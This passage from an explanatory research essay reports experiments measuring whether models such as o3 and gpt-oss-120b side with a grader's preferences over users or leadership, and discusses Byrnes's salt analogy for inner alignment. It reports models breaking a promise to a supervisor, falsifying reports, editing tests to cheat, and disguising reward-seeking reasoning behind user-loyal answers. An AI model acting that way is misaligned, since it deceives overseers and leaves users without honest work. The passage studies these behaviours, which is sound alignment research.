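Let $p$ be how often a copy uses a style when the grader favours it and the other party doesn't, and $q$ how often it does so when the preferences are swapped. Apart from a small correction for rates of 0 and 100 per cent, the measure is

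$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms make it easier to compare common styles with rare ones.

The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the user-pleasing training had a weaker effect than the other two.

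#### Results for o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version to cover every pairing of four parties and three choices of coding style. The fourth party, a fictional European law, was a control.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everything they read. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

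Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it later needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise and the gap calculated from these rates.

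| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing automatic tests of their code. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

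Both copies started with the same tendency to break promises, so a fixed tendency can't explain the late version's results. The copies chose differently because of what they had learned about the grader. This is evidence that the model's choices depend on predicted approval, as a model-based value would, but not that there is a further pull beyond the prediction. The experiments also measured only choices, so they have no counterpart to 'liking' and can't show whether a model feels anything.

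### Where the parallel with the salt test breaks

In the salt experiment, the rats' need changed overnight and they learned nothing new about the lever. Højmark and colleagues changed the models by training them on about 20 million tokens, or pieces of text, so their result is not instant revaluation in the sense used for rats. It is closer to the experiments in which rats became ill after eating a food in one cage and then saw the lever for that food in another. In both cases the learning happened away from the test, and the experimenters checked whether it carried over.

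Training on documents can also have unintended effects. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing two copies of the model removes only the effects they share.

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would leave the network unchanged, which is closer to the salt test, but a model may not believe the prompt or may recognise a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model said it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal to users even though its stated reason was reward-seeking. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the paper, describes a toy environment in which hints about reward conflict with direct instructions, and training for capabilities made a model favour the hints more strongly.

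A larger difference is that the documents changed which action would win the grader's approval, but not how much approval was worth. In the salt experiment, the lever still predicted salt, and the worth of salt changed. A true revaluation would make approval worthless, for example by convincing a model that nobody would ever use its score. A model that sought approval only to avoid being modified should then stop seeking it, while one that sought approval for its own sake might continue. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their test doesn't distinguish them.

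The o3 results also come from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have made it seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the documents failed to take hold. A check like theirs on gpt-oss-120b, using a version of Olmo trained to please its grader, would help decide between these explanations.

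### Which motives varied training favours

One explanation for the trend in o3 is that attention to the grader increases reward in almost every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

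Suppose that each training environment has its own trick for earning reward, and that a model at first uses that trick 20 times as often as it reasons about the grader. Success strengthens each trick only in its own environment, but it strengthens reasoning about the grader in all of them. If a fixed number of attempts is split equally among the environments, reasoning about the grader gets more practice than any single trick once there are more than 20 environments. If the model at first uses the trick 200 times as often, the threshold is 200 environments.

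The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. On a log-log plot of training variety against the initial frequency of reward-seeking, the boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line. This shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't show that it explains what happened in o3.

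The argument that varied training favours reward-seeking also applies to anything else that works widely. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Trying to do what users intend would also work everywhere if graders rewarded it. Variety alone therefore doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Training favours the model that follows the grader only if the grader at least occasionally rewards something other than what users want.

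Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a related argument to compare a model that seeks reward for its own sake with one that seeks it as a means to a hidden long-term goal. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere. But the second also needs some reasoning about when to stop seeking reward, which it may gradually lose if training never requires it. This is a conjecture about training, and testing it would require an experiment that makes approval worthless.

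### Byrnes's argument from salt to alignment

Byrnes saw the salt experiment as a clue to the inner alignment problem, the problem of making sure an AI pursues the goal its programmers intended. The rats pursued salt the first time they needed it, so their genes had somehow given them a suitable goal in advance. The difficulty, according to Byrnes, is that genes can't refer to a metal lever, which the rat's brain learns to represent in its own way.

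In the 2020 version of Byrnes's account, an innate circuit rewarded a rat short of sodium for thinking of the taste of salt. Programmers might copy this by training a separate module to recognise when an AI was thinking about some desirable outcome, and rewarding the AI for those thoughts. Byrnes found the idea interesting but didn't know whether it was a good one.

Readers soon pointed out that if the brain rewarded thoughts of salt, the rat could sit and think about salt instead of getting any. Byrnes accepted this and changed the proposal so that the reward depended on changes in how strongly the rat expected salt. The rat gains 1 when its expectation rises from 0 to 1, and loses 1 if it gives up the idea. A daydream therefore produces no net reward, for the same reason that the bonus for entering the red room cancels out, and the rat gains overall only if real salt arrives.

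Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, objected to the claim that evolution had installed the intended goal. Evolution selected rats for reproductive success, but they have no concept of it. They ended up with complicated machinery that happens to make them seek salt. On this view, the experiment is a warning that an agent's goals can turn out very different from what its training selected for.

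Byrnes replied that he and Yudkowsky were making different comparisons. Yudkowsky compared evolution to the process that trains a network, while Byrnes compared the genes, which steer a separate learning system during the animal's life, to code that a programmer writes by hand. Another reader thought both were partly right. Genes can apparently steer a brain towards a concrete target such as salt, but the absence of any drive for reproductive success suggests that abstract goals are much harder to install.

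Byrnes published corrections in 2022, and in 2024 recommended a newer article instead because the original contained "lots of mistakes and confusions". According to the newer article, the brain strongly predicts a salty taste only just before the salt arrives. If an AI worked the same way, this kind of steering would mostly affect what it was about to do, and its long-term plans would depend on a more general learned value.

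The salt experiment is evidence that a rat's brain can connect an unfamiliar object to a need it has never felt. The claim that programmers could give an AI a chosen goal in the same way is an argument by analogy, and nobody in the exchange supported it with an experiment on an artificial agent. Salt is also an unusually easy target. As Byrnes pointed out, taste receptors clearly signal when salt has arrived, so the learning system has a reliable signal to predict. No sensor detects honesty or what a user intends. Programmers would have to train the module on someone's judgement of these things, and an AI rewarded by that module could learn to satisfy the judgement without being honest or doing what the user intends.
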